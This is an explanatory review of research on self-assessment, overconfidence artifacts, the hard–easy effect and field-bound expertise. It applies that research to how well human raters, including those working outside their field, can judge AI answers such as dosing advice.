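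Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) called this explanation "noise plus bias". The noise is the imprecision of self-estimates, which leads low scorers to overestimate themselves and high scorers to underestimate themselves. The bias is the shared tendency to guess high or low, which determines which group makes the larger errors. People tend to rank themselves too low on hard tasks, so Burson and colleagues made a quiz harder by requiring very precise answers. McIntosh and Della Sala report that the worst performers then judged themselves fairly accurately, while the best greatly underestimated themselves. Noise plus bias predicts this reversal, which a lack of insight among the unskilled can't explain.

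It also answers an objection that Kruger and Dunning raised in 1999. They accepted that regression "virtually guarantees" some overestimation at the bottom, but argued that it should produce equally large errors at the top. In their data, the errors at the bottom were nearly four times as large. Regression combined with a shared optimistic bias is enough to produce that ratio. If people's estimates average the 65th percentile and rise by 0.3 points for each point of true rank at every skill level, the bottom quarter overestimates its rank by 41 points on average and the top quarter underestimates its rank by 11.

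*The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* (McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 2,043 hospital visitors by Claessens and colleagues that comes close to the case of no insight. On a quiz about Covid-19, the bottom quarter averaged about 35% and the top quarter about 55%, but people at every level rated their knowledge at around 7 out of 10. Subtracting quiz scores from a nearly constant rating makes the least informed people look the most overconfident. But when the same visitors stated how certain they were of each answer, the least informed were considerably less certain than the best informed.

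The limits of the scale may also contribute. Someone who scores 97 out of 100 can overestimate by at most three points but underestimate by up to 97. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, argue that this alone explains the pattern. Their data came from 665 economics students in Moscow, who predicted their statistics grade halfway through the exam and earned a bonus point if they came within three points. Their model assumes that each prediction equals the grade plus random error, unless that would take it past 0 or 100.

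The model's curve has the right general shape, but the claim that limits are enough to explain the pattern is too strong. The average grade was about 40, so most students were far from either limit. With the researchers' first estimate of the error size, 12.7 points, the curve did not match high scorers' predictions well. They got a close match by choosing an error size of 29.6, even though the gaps between predictions and grades had a standard deviation of only 13.

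### Is there a real effect underneath?

An artifact doesn't rule out a real difference in insight, and much of the later research has tried to separate the two. In *Unskilled, unaware, or both*, Krueger (a different psychologist from Kruger) and Mueller (2002) repeated the original design. They found that the lopsided errors disappeared when they statistically removed either regression or the general tendency to feel better than average. None of the traits they measured as candidates for the missing insight accounted for the errors.

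Kruger and Dunning replied in the same issue. In *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, Dunning (2022) maintains that the effect stays strong after correcting for unreliable test scores. He also cites Feld, Sauermann and de Grip (2017), who avoided double-dipping by sorting economics students by their grades in earlier courses and then comparing their predicted and actual marks on a new exam. The effect was smaller but still present, so luck on the test is only part of the explanation. This result is consistent with the noise-plus-bias account, which also predicts that the pattern will persist across separate tests.

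Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) looked for evidence that neither regression to the mean nor a shared bias could produce. They plotted people's self-estimated intelligence against their measured IQ and drew the best-fitting line. A shared bias moves that line up or down, and imprecise estimates make it flatter. But if people of low ability have especially poor insight, their estimates should scatter more widely around the line, or the line should bend. They found equal scatter across the whole range of IQ and concluded that the Dunning–Kruger effect is mostly a statistical artifact.

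Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, suspects that this result comes from how the researchers prepared the data. Participants had compared their intelligence with other people's, and the researchers converted these answers into IQ points in equal steps. A bell-shaped scale, with larger steps towards the extremes, would probably have been more appropriate. The choice of scale affects how widely the estimates scatter at each end.

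In *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025) did find the effect in other data, from a nationally representative group of British children. They applied the models of Gignac and Zajenkowski, and of a follow-up by Dunkel, Nedelec and van der Linden (2023), to 18 ability tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16 and to the children's own views of their schoolwork and cleverness. Self-assessments followed measured ability more closely among the more able children. However, according to McIntosh and colleagues, Gignac's later work (2024) suggests that any genuine bias of this kind is negligible in practice and affects only a small share of people at the extremes.

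Both camps cite a study by Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) in their favour. The study repeated the logic and grammar tests with more than 3,500 people each and compared mathematical models of how people judge their own answers. The best-fitting model assumed that poor performers were worse at telling whether an answer was right. Dunning says this confirms the 1999 theory. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, reply that the assumption improved the fit only slightly. When Jansen and colleagues plotted their data by quarters, as Kruger and Dunning had done, the two models' predictions looked identical. The study therefore supports a real difference in insight, but that difference explains very little of the pattern in Kruger and Dunning's graph.

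Dunning also points to evidence that doesn't depend on such graphs. Of 95 medical students learning to resuscitate patients, 36 failed the assessment, and only three of them realised they had failed. That alone proves little, because if almost everyone expects to pass, almost everyone who fails will be mistaken. But 19 of the 36 still didn't realise they had failed after watching themselves on video. Forgetting what they did can't explain this result, which is what one would expect of people who don't know what good resuscitation looks like.

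Dunning's last argument is that the misjudgments are real whatever causes them. Among more than 1,100 medical students on an obstetrics course, those who got a D+ or less had expected a B− on average. This is a fair point for anyone choosing raters, because a company that gave medical questions to the people who rated their own medical knowledge highest would pick many unsuitable raters. That would be true whether low performers are especially bad at judging themselves or people in general judge themselves imprecisely.

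### Are the most able the most overconfident?

The economists Dawson and de Meza (2026) propose in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk* that overconfidence evolved as a signal of ability. On their theory, acting on inflated self-belief harms capable people less, because they fail less often, and they gain more when others believe in them. Capable people should therefore be more overconfident, the opposite of the Dunning–Kruger pattern.

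To test the prediction, they reanalysed a replication of the Cornell experiments that had several thousand participants. *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life* (2026), their article for general readers, explains the method. Sorting people by test score puts the unlucky ones in the bottom group and makes them look overconfident. The reanalysis avoids this by sorting people by the score they expected. People with high expectations did better on the test, but they also overestimated themselves more.

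Sorting by expectations also creates an illusion. Suppose that among the people with no insight, whose estimates average 65, the quarter with the highest estimates averages 85 and the quarter with the lowest averages 45. Their estimates are unrelated to their ranks, so both groups have a true average rank of 50. The high estimators overestimate their rank by 35 points and the low estimators underestimate theirs by 5, purely because of how we sorted them. Dawson and de Meza know this, and their final analysis allows for randomness in both scores and expectations.

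Their conclusion therefore depends on how the statistical model divides up that randomness. The most able people can be the most overconfident only if expectations rise faster than ability. In most of the studies above, expectations rise much more slowly, and Dawson and de Meza have to attribute the difference to noise. If a defensible change of method can reverse the original effect, the evidence for that effect is weak, though one reanalysis is not enough to establish the reversed effect.

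### Confidence in each answer

All of these studies depend on global estimates. McIntosh and colleagues designed their 2022 experiment to measure insight through confidence in individual answers, and a journal reviewed their plan before they collected the data. The 151 participants were students and graduates, mostly from the University of Edinburgh. Each puzzle showed a grid of shapes with a gap, and participants chose which of two shapes filled it. They first answered 48 puzzles, used only to measure skill. They then answered another 90 and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 ("very uncertain") to 4 ("very certain"). At the end they estimated their rank and their score on those 90.

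Separate sets of puzzles for skill and for error ruled out double-dipping, and the Dunning–Kruger pattern still appeared. People with less skill overestimated themselves more, with a rank correlation of −0.57 between skill and error for estimated rank and −0.43 for estimated score. The confidence ratings then allowed the researchers to check whether poor insight was responsible. They compared accuracy, measured as d′, with three aspects of confidence:

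| Aspect of confidence | Rank correlation with accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive sensitivity (meta-d′) | 0.66 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Metacognitive efficiency (meta-d′/d′) | −0.13 | −0.29 to 0.05 |
| Metacognitive bias (average confidence, giving right and wrong answers equal weight) | 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.45 |

Weak performers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, as the dual-burden account predicts. But efficiency, meaning how well people used the information they had, showed no clear relation to accuracy. Weak performers were also less confident than strong ones. Everyone gave similarly low confidence ratings to their wrong answers, and strong performers differed by giving high ratings to their right ones. The weakest performers, who found nearly every puzzle too hard, gave an average rating of about 2.3, the same as the strongest performers gave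 when they got a puzzle wrong.

A critic could object that people who are barely above chance should choose a rating near 1. McIntosh and colleagues answer that even the best performers don't go that low when they are unsure, perhaps because "very uncertain" sounds like admitting the answer is wrong. The ratings are not probabilities, so we can't tell from them whether 2.3 was too high, but they do show that people with low skill were not highly confident.

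The global estimates fit what noise plus bias predicts. They correlated only 0.43 and 0.47 with actual performance. People slightly overestimated their rank, placing themselves at the 58th percentile on average, and the lowest performers made the largest errors. They underestimated their scores, guessing 62 on average when the true average was 78 on a scale where guessing earns 0, and here the highest performers made the largest errors.

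The researchers also used path analysis, which splits a correlation into the routes by which one variable might influence another. Nearly all of the link between skill and overestimation ran through people's scores on the 90 puzzles. For estimated rank, that route had a strength of −0.68, while the measures of insight contributed 0.14 in the opposite direction. This result is less decisive than it looks because the researchers calculate the error by subtracting performance from the self-estimate, which gives performance a built-in advantage over insight as a predictor of the error. The analysis also doesn't explain why people's estimates follow their performance so loosely.

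McIntosh and Della Sala describe an earlier experiment by the same group that avoids that problem by changing performance directly. People pointed at dots that flashed on a touchscreen. At first, those with poor aim overestimated their success the most and had less insight into which attempts had hit. The researchers then gave people with poor aim larger dots and people with good aim smaller ones, so that everyone hit about half the time. People with poor aim still had less insight, but they no longer overestimated themselves more than the others. If poor insight had caused them to overestimate themselves more, that difference should have remained too.

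The group's study of October 2026 tested knowledge of a subject, which the puzzles and dots did not, so it comes closer to the situation of a rater working in an unfamiliar field. In January 2022, McIntosh and colleagues gave 537 British adults 30 true-or-false statements about viruses, vaccines and probability, such as "antibiotics can kill viruses". Participants rated their confidence in each answer on a four-point scale from "not at all confident" to "very confident". People who knew more were more confident, with a correlation of 0.26 even after the researchers gave right and wrong answers equal weight. The line through the data rises from an average confidence of 2.0 at the lowest score to 2.7 at the highest. Less knowledgeable people's confidence again differed less between their right and wrong answers.

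The researchers tested whether people who doubted vaccines and official Covid advice were ignorant and overconfident. More sceptical people knew somewhat less, but they were also slightly less confident (a correlation of −0.12). Only 21 participants leaned towards scepticism overall, so the study can't rule out overconfidence among committed opponents of vaccination. The test also didn't meet the requirements for calculating meta-d′, so we still don't know whether metacognitive efficiency is unrelated to knowledge of a real subject.

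### What low skill does to a rater's confidence

The part of the dual-burden account that has held up for raters is that someone who doesn't know enough to judge an answer also has less information for deciding whether to trust that judgment. This doesn't require any special blindness or arrogance, and it can seriously impair even a rater who monitors themselves perfectly.

Suppose a specialist and an expert from a neighbouring field each judge 100 equally hard AI answers. The specialist is right on 90 and the neighbouring expert on 60. Both rate their confidence in each verdict as accurately as their knowledge allows, and each passes the less confident half of their verdicts to someone who never errs. The 50 verdicts the specialist passes on include nine or ten of their 10 mistakes. The neighbouring expert's 50 include only about 23 of their 40 mistakes, so about 17 remain among the verdicts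 they keep. Telling the neighbouring expert to be more humble would not help, because lowering every confidence rating equally would leave the same verdicts in the less confident half.

Both sides of the dispute accept that a mistaken rule can make people genuinely overconfident, though McIntosh and Della Sala regard such cases as exceptions. Dunning describes an experiment that asked how much £100 would be worth after 20 years at 5% interest, compounded every year. The correct answer is £265. Some people assume that money grows in a straight line and confidently answer £200, while people with no firm theory are more aware that they don't know. Many people also follow a wrong rule in the card puzzles from 1999. Given the cards A, 7, B and 4, and asked to test the claim that every card with a vowel has an odd number on the other side, they turn over A and 7, but the right choice is A and 4.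 A rater who believes in straight-line growth would mark an AI system's answer of £265 as wrong and see no reason to ask anyone else.

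## Why raters look overconfident on hard questions

People tend to report too much confidence on hard questions and too little on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described it in 1977. In one of their experiments, people judged whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia and got 53% right, little better than guessing. Plous writes in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* that people report 65% to 70% confidence on tasks this hard. When people get more than about 75% of questions right, they usually report too little confidence.

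Specialist questions are harder for laypeople than for specialists, which can distort any comparison of the two groups' confidence. Suppose a specialist judges 90% of AI answers correctly and a layperson 60%, and both report 75% confidence on average. The layperson looks overconfident by 15 points and the specialist underconfident by 15. Before concluding that laypeople have less insight into their own accuracy, a reader needs to know how much of such a gap comes from the way the study was done.

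### Random error in reports and scores

Suppose a rater judges 1,000 AI answers, has a 60% chance of being right on each, and feels 60% sure every time. The rater's reported confidence will still vary, because people give higher or lower numbers for reasons unrelated to the answer, such as tiredness.

| Reported confidence | Verdicts | Right | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 270 (60%) | −10 points |
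| 60% | 300 | 180 (60%) | 0 |
| 70% | 150 | 90 (60%) | +10 points |
| 90% | 100 | 60 (60%) | +30 points |

Verdicts given with 90% confidence look badly overconfident, and those given with 50% confidence look underconfident. Over all 1,000 verdicts, mean confidence and accuracy are both 60%.

Real reports are not pure noise, but Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) showed in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* that well-calibrated judgments plus random error can reproduce patterns that researchers had taken for bias. Their result also explained why two lines of research had reached opposite conclusions. Researchers who grouped answers by reported confidence, as in the table, found overconfidence, while those who grouped judgments by the correct probability found that people's reports were too cautious. Regression to the mean, which also shapes the Dunning–Kruger graphs, can produce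 both results from the same data.

Luck in the scores also contributes to those graphs, in a similar way. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) gives an example in which people have a true accuracy of 75% on every set of questions and always report 75% confidence. If they happen to score 70% on one set, that set looks harder and they look five points overconfident on it.

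Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out how generally this happens. Let d be the share of right answers on a test and f the mean confidence, so that overconfidence is f − d. Across a series of tests, the covariance between accuracy and overconfidence is

$$\text{cov}(d,\, f-d) = \text{sd}(d)\,[\,\text{sd}(f)\,\text{corr}(d,f) - \text{sd}(d)\,]$$

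A negative value is a hard–easy effect, and the value is always negative if confidence varies less than accuracy from test to test, as it usually does. In the studies that Juslin and colleagues reviewed, accuracy varied about twice as much as confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated rater shows the effect on tests of ordinary length, because luck changes scores in ways the rater can't predict. A bored student who rushes through a 45-minute experiment in three minutes, giving reports unrelated to the questions, also shows it. Finding the effect therefore doesn't help distinguish good raters from bad ones.

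### Questions that mislead

Almost everyone asked whether New York or Rome is farther north answers New York, but the right answer is Rome. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that quizzes contain too many questions like this. On their theory, people who don't know an answer rely on a cue, and their confidence reflects how often that cue has worked before. For example, someone guessing which of two West German cities is larger might pick the one with a football team in the top division. When only one of the two had such a team, it was the larger city 91% of the time. Someone who relied on this cue and reported 91% confidence would be well calibrated over all such pairs, but on a quiz made up mostly of exceptions they would be just as confident and usually wrong.

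Gigerenzer and colleagues tested this on 80 students in Konstanz. The students answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. They also compared the populations of 300 pairs of cities, formed from a random sample of large West German cities.

| Questions | Mean confidence | Right | Right when 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, selected by researchers | 66.7% | 52.9% | 72.4% |
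| Cities, drawn at random | 70.8% | 71.7% | 90.8% |

Average overconfidence disappeared with the random sample. It returned when the researchers looked only at 50 city pairs as difficult as the general-knowledge questions. They took this as evidence that selection was responsible, not the subject of the questions. But choosing pairs by how often people got them wrong also makes the set harder, so this comparison can't show whether selection or difficulty caused the overconfidence.

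The theory gives less reason to trust the calibration of people who rate AI answers outside their field. It predicts good calibration only where people have learned from experience how reliable their cues are, as German students had with German cities. A biologist who judges dosing advice by the quality of its biochemistry may never have learned how often that cue misleads.

Training an AI system on human approval could also expose raters to more answers on which their usual cues fail, much as a quiz-setter does by picking exceptions. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this training leaves mainly the mistakes that reviewers miss. If they are right, raters' overconfidence would be more than an artifact of an odd quiz, because they would face such answers in practice.

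### Scales that stop at 50%

When there are two possible verdicts, researchers usually ask for confidence between 50% and 100%, since anyone who thinks a verdict is probably wrong should choose the other one. At each end of this scale, reporting errors can move confidence in only one direction. Suppose a rater guesses every time, and random error pushes each report up or down by 10 points with equal probability. Half the reports will be 60%. The other half would be 40%, but the scale stops at 50%, so mean confidence is 55%. Since guesses are right half the time, the rater looks five points overconfident. At the top of the scale, the same error makes a rater who is always right, and knows it, look five points underconfident.

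Using almost 40,000 answers from their laboratory, Juslin and colleagues estimated that reporting errors had a standard deviation of about 14 points. They calculated that, with errors of this size, the ends of the scale alone would produce six points of overconfidence at 50% accuracy and six points of underconfidence at 100%. The lower limit matters even more when accuracy falls below 50%, as it can when wrong answers look convincing. A rater who is right 40% of the time will appear at least 10 points overconfident, because the scale doesn't go below 50%.

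Extending the confidence scale below 50% doesn't solve the problem. In a second experiment, Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 47 students a scale from 0% to 100%. Nearly half never reported confidence below 50%, and such reports made up only about 1% of all answers. On the selected questions, these students were overconfident by 14.4 points, compared with 16.4 points for students using the usual scale. The 50% limit seems to come mainly from offering two answers, since people can switch to the other one instead of reporting low confidence.

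### What remains after correction

Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996) raised the strongest objections to the selection theory in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*. They cited an experiment in which Griffin and Tversky drew pairs of American states at random and asked people which had the larger population. People were 75% confident and 68% accurate, and they were more overconfident on harder questions about the same states. Brenner and colleagues also looked at about 25 sets of randomly drawn questions. People were overconfident on all five sets where they got 65% or less right, by an average of seven points, and underconfident on all four sets where they got more than 78% right, by an average of five points.

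Juslin and colleagues answered with a larger review of 95 question sets that researchers had selected and 35 that they had drawn at random. Mean confidence was 73% for both kinds, but accuracy was 64% on the selected sets and 72% on the random ones. To allow for difficulty, they then compared hard selected sets with hard random sets of the same accuracy, about 65% on average. Overconfidence was 10 points on the selected sets and 5 on the random ones. So selection seems to explain about half of the overconfidence on hard questions, though the studies differed in other ways too.

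They then tried to remove the other artifacts from 17 random sets collected in their own laboratory. Before correction, each 10-point drop in accuracy came with 6.3 more points of overconfidence. Correcting only for the ends of the scale reduced this to 4.1 points. Correcting only for luck in the scores, by using some questions to measure difficulty and others to measure overconfidence, reduced it to 4.2 points. Both corrections together reduced it to 2.0 points.

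Juslin and colleagues' data don't quite justify their conclusion that the hard–easy effect had almost vanished. The 95% interval around the final figure runs from slightly below zero to 4.7 points, which is consistent with no effect but also with one almost as large as the uncorrected 5.3 points across all 35 random sets. The researchers also advise caution, since each correction adds its own assumptions.

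A later experiment could have helped settle whether sampling or difficulty matters more. Hoffrage (2011), in *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic*, planned to compare random sets of questions about German and American cities, with the American set meant to be harder for German participants. But they did practically as well on both, so the sets did not differ in difficulty as planned.

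### Why statistical overconfidence is still costly

Brenner and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who tells clients they have a 99% chance of winning, but wins only 75% of those cases. A client who turns down a settlement on this advice is no better off if the lawyer's overconfidence comes from random error rather than vanity. The cause also makes no difference to a company that relies on the rater in the first table. If it accepted every verdict reported at 90% confidence, it would expect 10 mistakes in 100 and get 40.

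The right remedy depends on the cause. Lowering all of this rater's reports by 10 points would make the rater underconfident on average, but the verdicts originally reported at 90% would still look 20 points overconfident.

Brenner and colleagues recommend measuring overconfidence as mean confidence minus overall accuracy, which doesn't depend on how the researcher groups the answers. They used this measure in an experiment with 39 Stanford students, who learned only three personality traits of other students, such as "extrovert", and predicted how those students had answered 78 questions, such as whether they enjoyed gambling. Mean confidence was 72.1% and accuracy was 59.6%, a gap of 12.5 points. If reporting errors were as large as in the quiz data of Juslin and colleagues, the limit at 50% would explain only about four of those points. The students' confidence closely followed how typical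 an answer seemed for the personality described, which suggests that they trusted stereotypes too much.

### Hard tasks make people overestimate their scores and underrate their rank

Moore and Healy asked 82 students to take 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. After each quiz, the students estimated their own score and that of another participant picked at random. Overplacement here means the student's expected lead over the other participant minus the student's actual lead.

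| Quizzes | Mean score | Mean estimate of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

Before the quizzes, students expected everyone, including themselves, to score about 5.4. Moore and Healy explain the results by how people update such an expectation:

$$\text{estimate} = \alpha \times \text{prior expectation} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{impression from the quiz}$$

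The weight α, between 0 and 1, is larger when the impression is less reliable. Students had a fairly good impression of how they had done on a hard quiz, so they lowered their estimate of their own score most of the way. They knew less about the other person and lowered that estimate less, to about 2.9. They therefore overestimated both scores, the other person's more than their own. The limit at zero probably contributed as well.

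A rater facing specialist material may therefore believe that other raters would do better and still overestimate how many of their own verdicts are right. Overprecision varied less with difficulty. The students also gave a probability for each possible score, and Moore and Healy used these to calculate ranges that should have contained the true score about 90% of the time. The ranges contained it only 73% of the time and were too narrow on easy, medium and hard quizzes.

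### Checking a claim that raters are overconfident

A reader who comes across such a claim can ask four questions about the study behind it.

1. How did the researchers choose the AI answers? A random sample of the answers raters normally see can support a claim about ordinary rating work. Answers chosen because they had fooled people will make almost any rater look overconfident, though they may be the right choice for testing how raters cope with deliberate deception.
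2. What did the confidence scale allow? If it started at 50% and raters were right about half the time, any reporting error would have made them look overconfident. Ratings such as "very confident" can't be compared with accuracy at all.
3. Were the answers equally hard for the groups being compared? Specialists and laypeople who judge the same answers usually differ in accuracy, which can create a gap in overconfidence by itself. A fairer comparison uses answers on which the groups are about equally accurate, and measures that accuracy on different answers from those used to measure overconfidence.
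4. Does the figure cover all verdicts or only the most confident ones? Random error is enough to make verdicts reported at 90% look overconfident, even when the rater's mean confidence matches their accuracy.

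## What carries over from a neighbouring field

A molecular biologist who rates dosing advice can use general methods that work in many fields, such as checking a calculation. Specialists also spot errors quickly by recognising a large number of patterns, which they have to learn separately for each field. Researchers know less about self-monitoring, and in particular whether people who can tell when to trust their judgements in their own field can still do so in a neighbouring one.

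### Why expertise is tied to its field

Much of what psychologists know about expertise comes from chess. De Groot found that masters consider no more moves than weaker players do. Masters think about good moves from the start, while weaker players spend a lot of time analysing bad ones.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested what players of different strength take in when they look at a board. A master, a strong amateur and a beginner each saw a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. The table shows how many pieces each player placed correctly on the first attempt.

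| Player | Middle game (24–26 pieces) | Endgame (12–15 pieces) |
|---|---|---|
| Master | 16 | 8 |
| Strong amateur | 8 | 7 |
| Beginner | 4 | 4 |

The researchers also scattered pieces at random over the board. The master did no better than the beginner on these positions, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on positions from real games. So the master's short-term memory was no larger than the other players'. Chase and Simon proposed that masters recognise familiar groups of four or five pieces and remember each group as a single item, which they can't do when the pieces are placed at random.

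Three players is a tiny sample, but de Groot had already found the same gap between masters and weaker players on real positions. The result for random boards needs a small correction, because pooled data from later experiments show that strong players keep a slight advantage even without the familiar patterns.

Patterns from a nearby field can also mislead. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't at first explain how they knew, but interviewers worked through past cases with them and identified the signs, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A nurse trained only on adult wards might find such a sign reassuring, whereas a layperson would have no opinion about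 it.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, and Klein studied firefighters and others whose intuitions were often right. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The field must contain reliable cues to what is going on, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

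An experienced fire commander meets both conditions when judging whether a building will collapse. A trader guessing which share will rise doesn't meet the first, because the price already reflects any useful public information. Kahneman and Klein also cite Tetlock's long study of political forecasting, in which highly educated experts were no better at long-term predictions than untrained newspaper readers. A specialist's advantage over an expert from a neighbouring field therefore depends on the field, and is large when judging an infant's health but almost zero when judging a forecast of world politics in 2050.

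Drug dosing mostly meets the first condition, since Kahneman and Klein class medicine as a fairly regular field. The biologist doesn't meet the second, because they have never prescribed a dose and seen what happened to the patient. Rating thousands of dosing answers wouldn't make up for this if nobody told the biologist which ratings were wrong.

Feedback must also not be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed good at predicting which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. His predictions came true because he checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues and infected them by not washing his hands between patients.

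People may be skilled at one task and unskilled at a similar one within the same profession, so a job title is only a rough guide to what someone can rate. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and consider it the norm. Auditors may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud much less well. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail. Financial analysts may be good at judging whether a company will succeed without being good at judging whether its shares are underpriced.

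Professionals and their employers both have trouble telling where a professional's expertise ends. Kahneman was thinking of financiers and intelligence analysts, who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments and then feel equally sure about long-term ones. Klein was thinking of engineers and weather forecasters, who tend to refuse questions outside their competence and know whom to ask instead. They suggest that people learn the limits of their expertise in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. This is plausible, but it rests on examples they knew, not on a measured comparison. If it is right, two experts from neighbouring fields with the same knowledge of pharmacology could differ greatly as raters because of their professions.

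### What a biologist can catch in a dosing answer

Each of the biologist's general skills can catch certain errors in a dosing answer but misses others.

| Skill | An error it can catch | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and units | At 15 mg per kilogram, a 20 kg child should get 300 mg, but the answer says 3,000 mg | A correct calculation that starts from the wrong dose per kilogram |
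| Checking for consistency | The answer says that the kidneys remove the drug, then says that kidney failure has no effect on the dose | An answer that gives the same wrong dose from beginning to end |
| Statistical reasoning | The answer calls a drug safe because none of the 12 patients in a trial had a serious reaction | A sound trial whose patients differ from this one in a way that only a clinician would think important |
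| Reading the literature | The trial that the answer cites doesn't exist, or tested another drug | A danger that the rater never thinks of looking up |

The statistical example shows how useful a general skill can be. A drug that seriously harmed one patient in ten would still leave 12 patients unharmed 28% of the time, and anyone who can do this calculation can reject the claim of safety without knowing the drug. But the skill helps only if the rater uses it. Kahneman and Klein recall a 1969 study in which Tversky and Kahneman asked expert statisticians and methodologists, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how large a sample they would choose for realistic studies. The experts chose badly when they relied on intuition, even though they knew the rules for getting the right answer.

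The earlier answer that explains methotrexate's enzyme correctly and then recommends a daily tablet for arthritis would pass all four checks. It contains no faulty sum or contradiction. The biologist could find the error in minutes by searching the prescribing information, but would first have to suspect that something was wrong. A daily tablet looks ordinary to someone who doesn't know how methotrexate is normally taken. Kahneman and Klein regard noticing that a case is abnormal as a mark of real expertise, and it depends on knowing what is normal.

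Checking for consistency can even make matters worse because, according to Kahneman and Klein, people's confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than how good it is. The biologist who finds no contradiction between the enzyme and the dose may become surer of the dose, although the two facts have almost nothing to do with each other. People also can't feel the difference between an intuition that comes from skill and one that doesn't, so the biologist may trust their sense that the schedule is right as much as their sense that the biochemistry is right.

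The biologist would probably accept the objection as soon as a pharmacist raised it. Similarly, Kahneman and Klein observe that chess grandmasters who couldn't have found one of Kasparov's moves could see it was right once someone led them through it.

### Close and distant reviewers of the same proposals

Research funders regularly ask scientists to judge work outside their speciality, so grant review is one of the better places to study how reviewers' distance from a subject affects their judgements. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment within a real competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 accomplished medical scientists to score the 150 short proposals the school had received for research on hormone-related disease. About a third of the reviewers had published on the disease, another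 third had not but had co-authored papers with someone who had, and the rest had done neither.

Each evaluator received 15 randomly chosen proposals, without the applicants' names, and scored their likely impact from 1 to 10. The researchers measured each evaluator's distance from a proposal by comparing the proposal's standard subject keywords with those of the evaluator's own publications.

Scores rose steadily with distance. The most distant pairings scored about one point higher than the closest, or 0.86 points higher after adjusting for some evaluators being more generous than others. That is a large effect, given that scores had a standard deviation of 2.6. Boudreau and colleagues think people who know the subject find more faults because problems of feasibility and method are subtle, while a proposal's promise is easy to see.

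The paper also considers two other explanations, and the results fit neither. The average score changed with evaluators' distance from the work and the spread did not, which is the opposite of what one would expect if distance only made evaluators less precise. The very closest evaluators were not especially harsh, although one would expect them to be if evaluators marked down close work because they saw the applicants as rivals. But nobody knows how good the proposals really were, so the experiment can't rule out that the closest evaluators were too severe.

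Distant evaluators in this experiment disagreed with one another no more than close ones did, so a company that relied on disagreement among raters to detect work too difficult for them would have had no warning. Averaging more of the distant evaluators' scores would have reduced random error, but it wouldn't have revealed a flaw that all of them overlooked.

The choice of evaluators also affected the ranking. When the researchers used only the closest evaluators' scores, the average proposal moved by about 32 places out of 150, compared with about 50 if the two rankings were unrelated. Some of this movement is noise, because a ranking based on fewer scores is less stable. When the researchers tried to remove the noise, the closest evaluators' ranking differed even more from everyone else's among the best proposals. This suggests, though only indirectly, that specialists see distinctions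 between good proposals that others don't.

Specialists gave lower scores to proposals that combined subjects in ways new to the medical literature, penalising them as much as evaluators with more distant expertise did. Either the unusual proposals were worse or none of the evaluators had the right patterns for judging them.

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied actual funding decisions at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and measured the quality of applications. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), explains the measure. Li collected nearly 100,000 applications and counted later citations of the research they described. Li could do this even for rejected applications because applicants had often nearly finished the work and published it anyway. Li classed a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's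 work in the previous five years.

Close reviewers are likely to have cited good scientists, which could make closeness look more helpful than it is. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but differed in how many of those reviewers were permanent committee members. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones.

In the draft, each additional close permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about the same effect as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. Close reviewers thus favoured work like their own. They were also better at recognising good work, so decisions about applicants close to a permanent member depended more on quality. This benefit slightly outweighed the harm from favouritism. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical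 science gets funded?* (2017), excluding close reviewers would have lowered the average quality of funded projects by around 3%.

The two studies disagree about whether closeness makes reviewers kinder or harsher. Boudreau and colleagues note that their evaluators worked alone and didn't know the applicants' names, whereas NIH committees know the names and discuss the applications together. Rating AI answers is more like evaluating applications in the Boudreau study, since a rater has no colleague's career to protect. The rater can still use the specialist knowledge that helped NIH reviewers, which strengthens the case for assigning raters to subjects they know.

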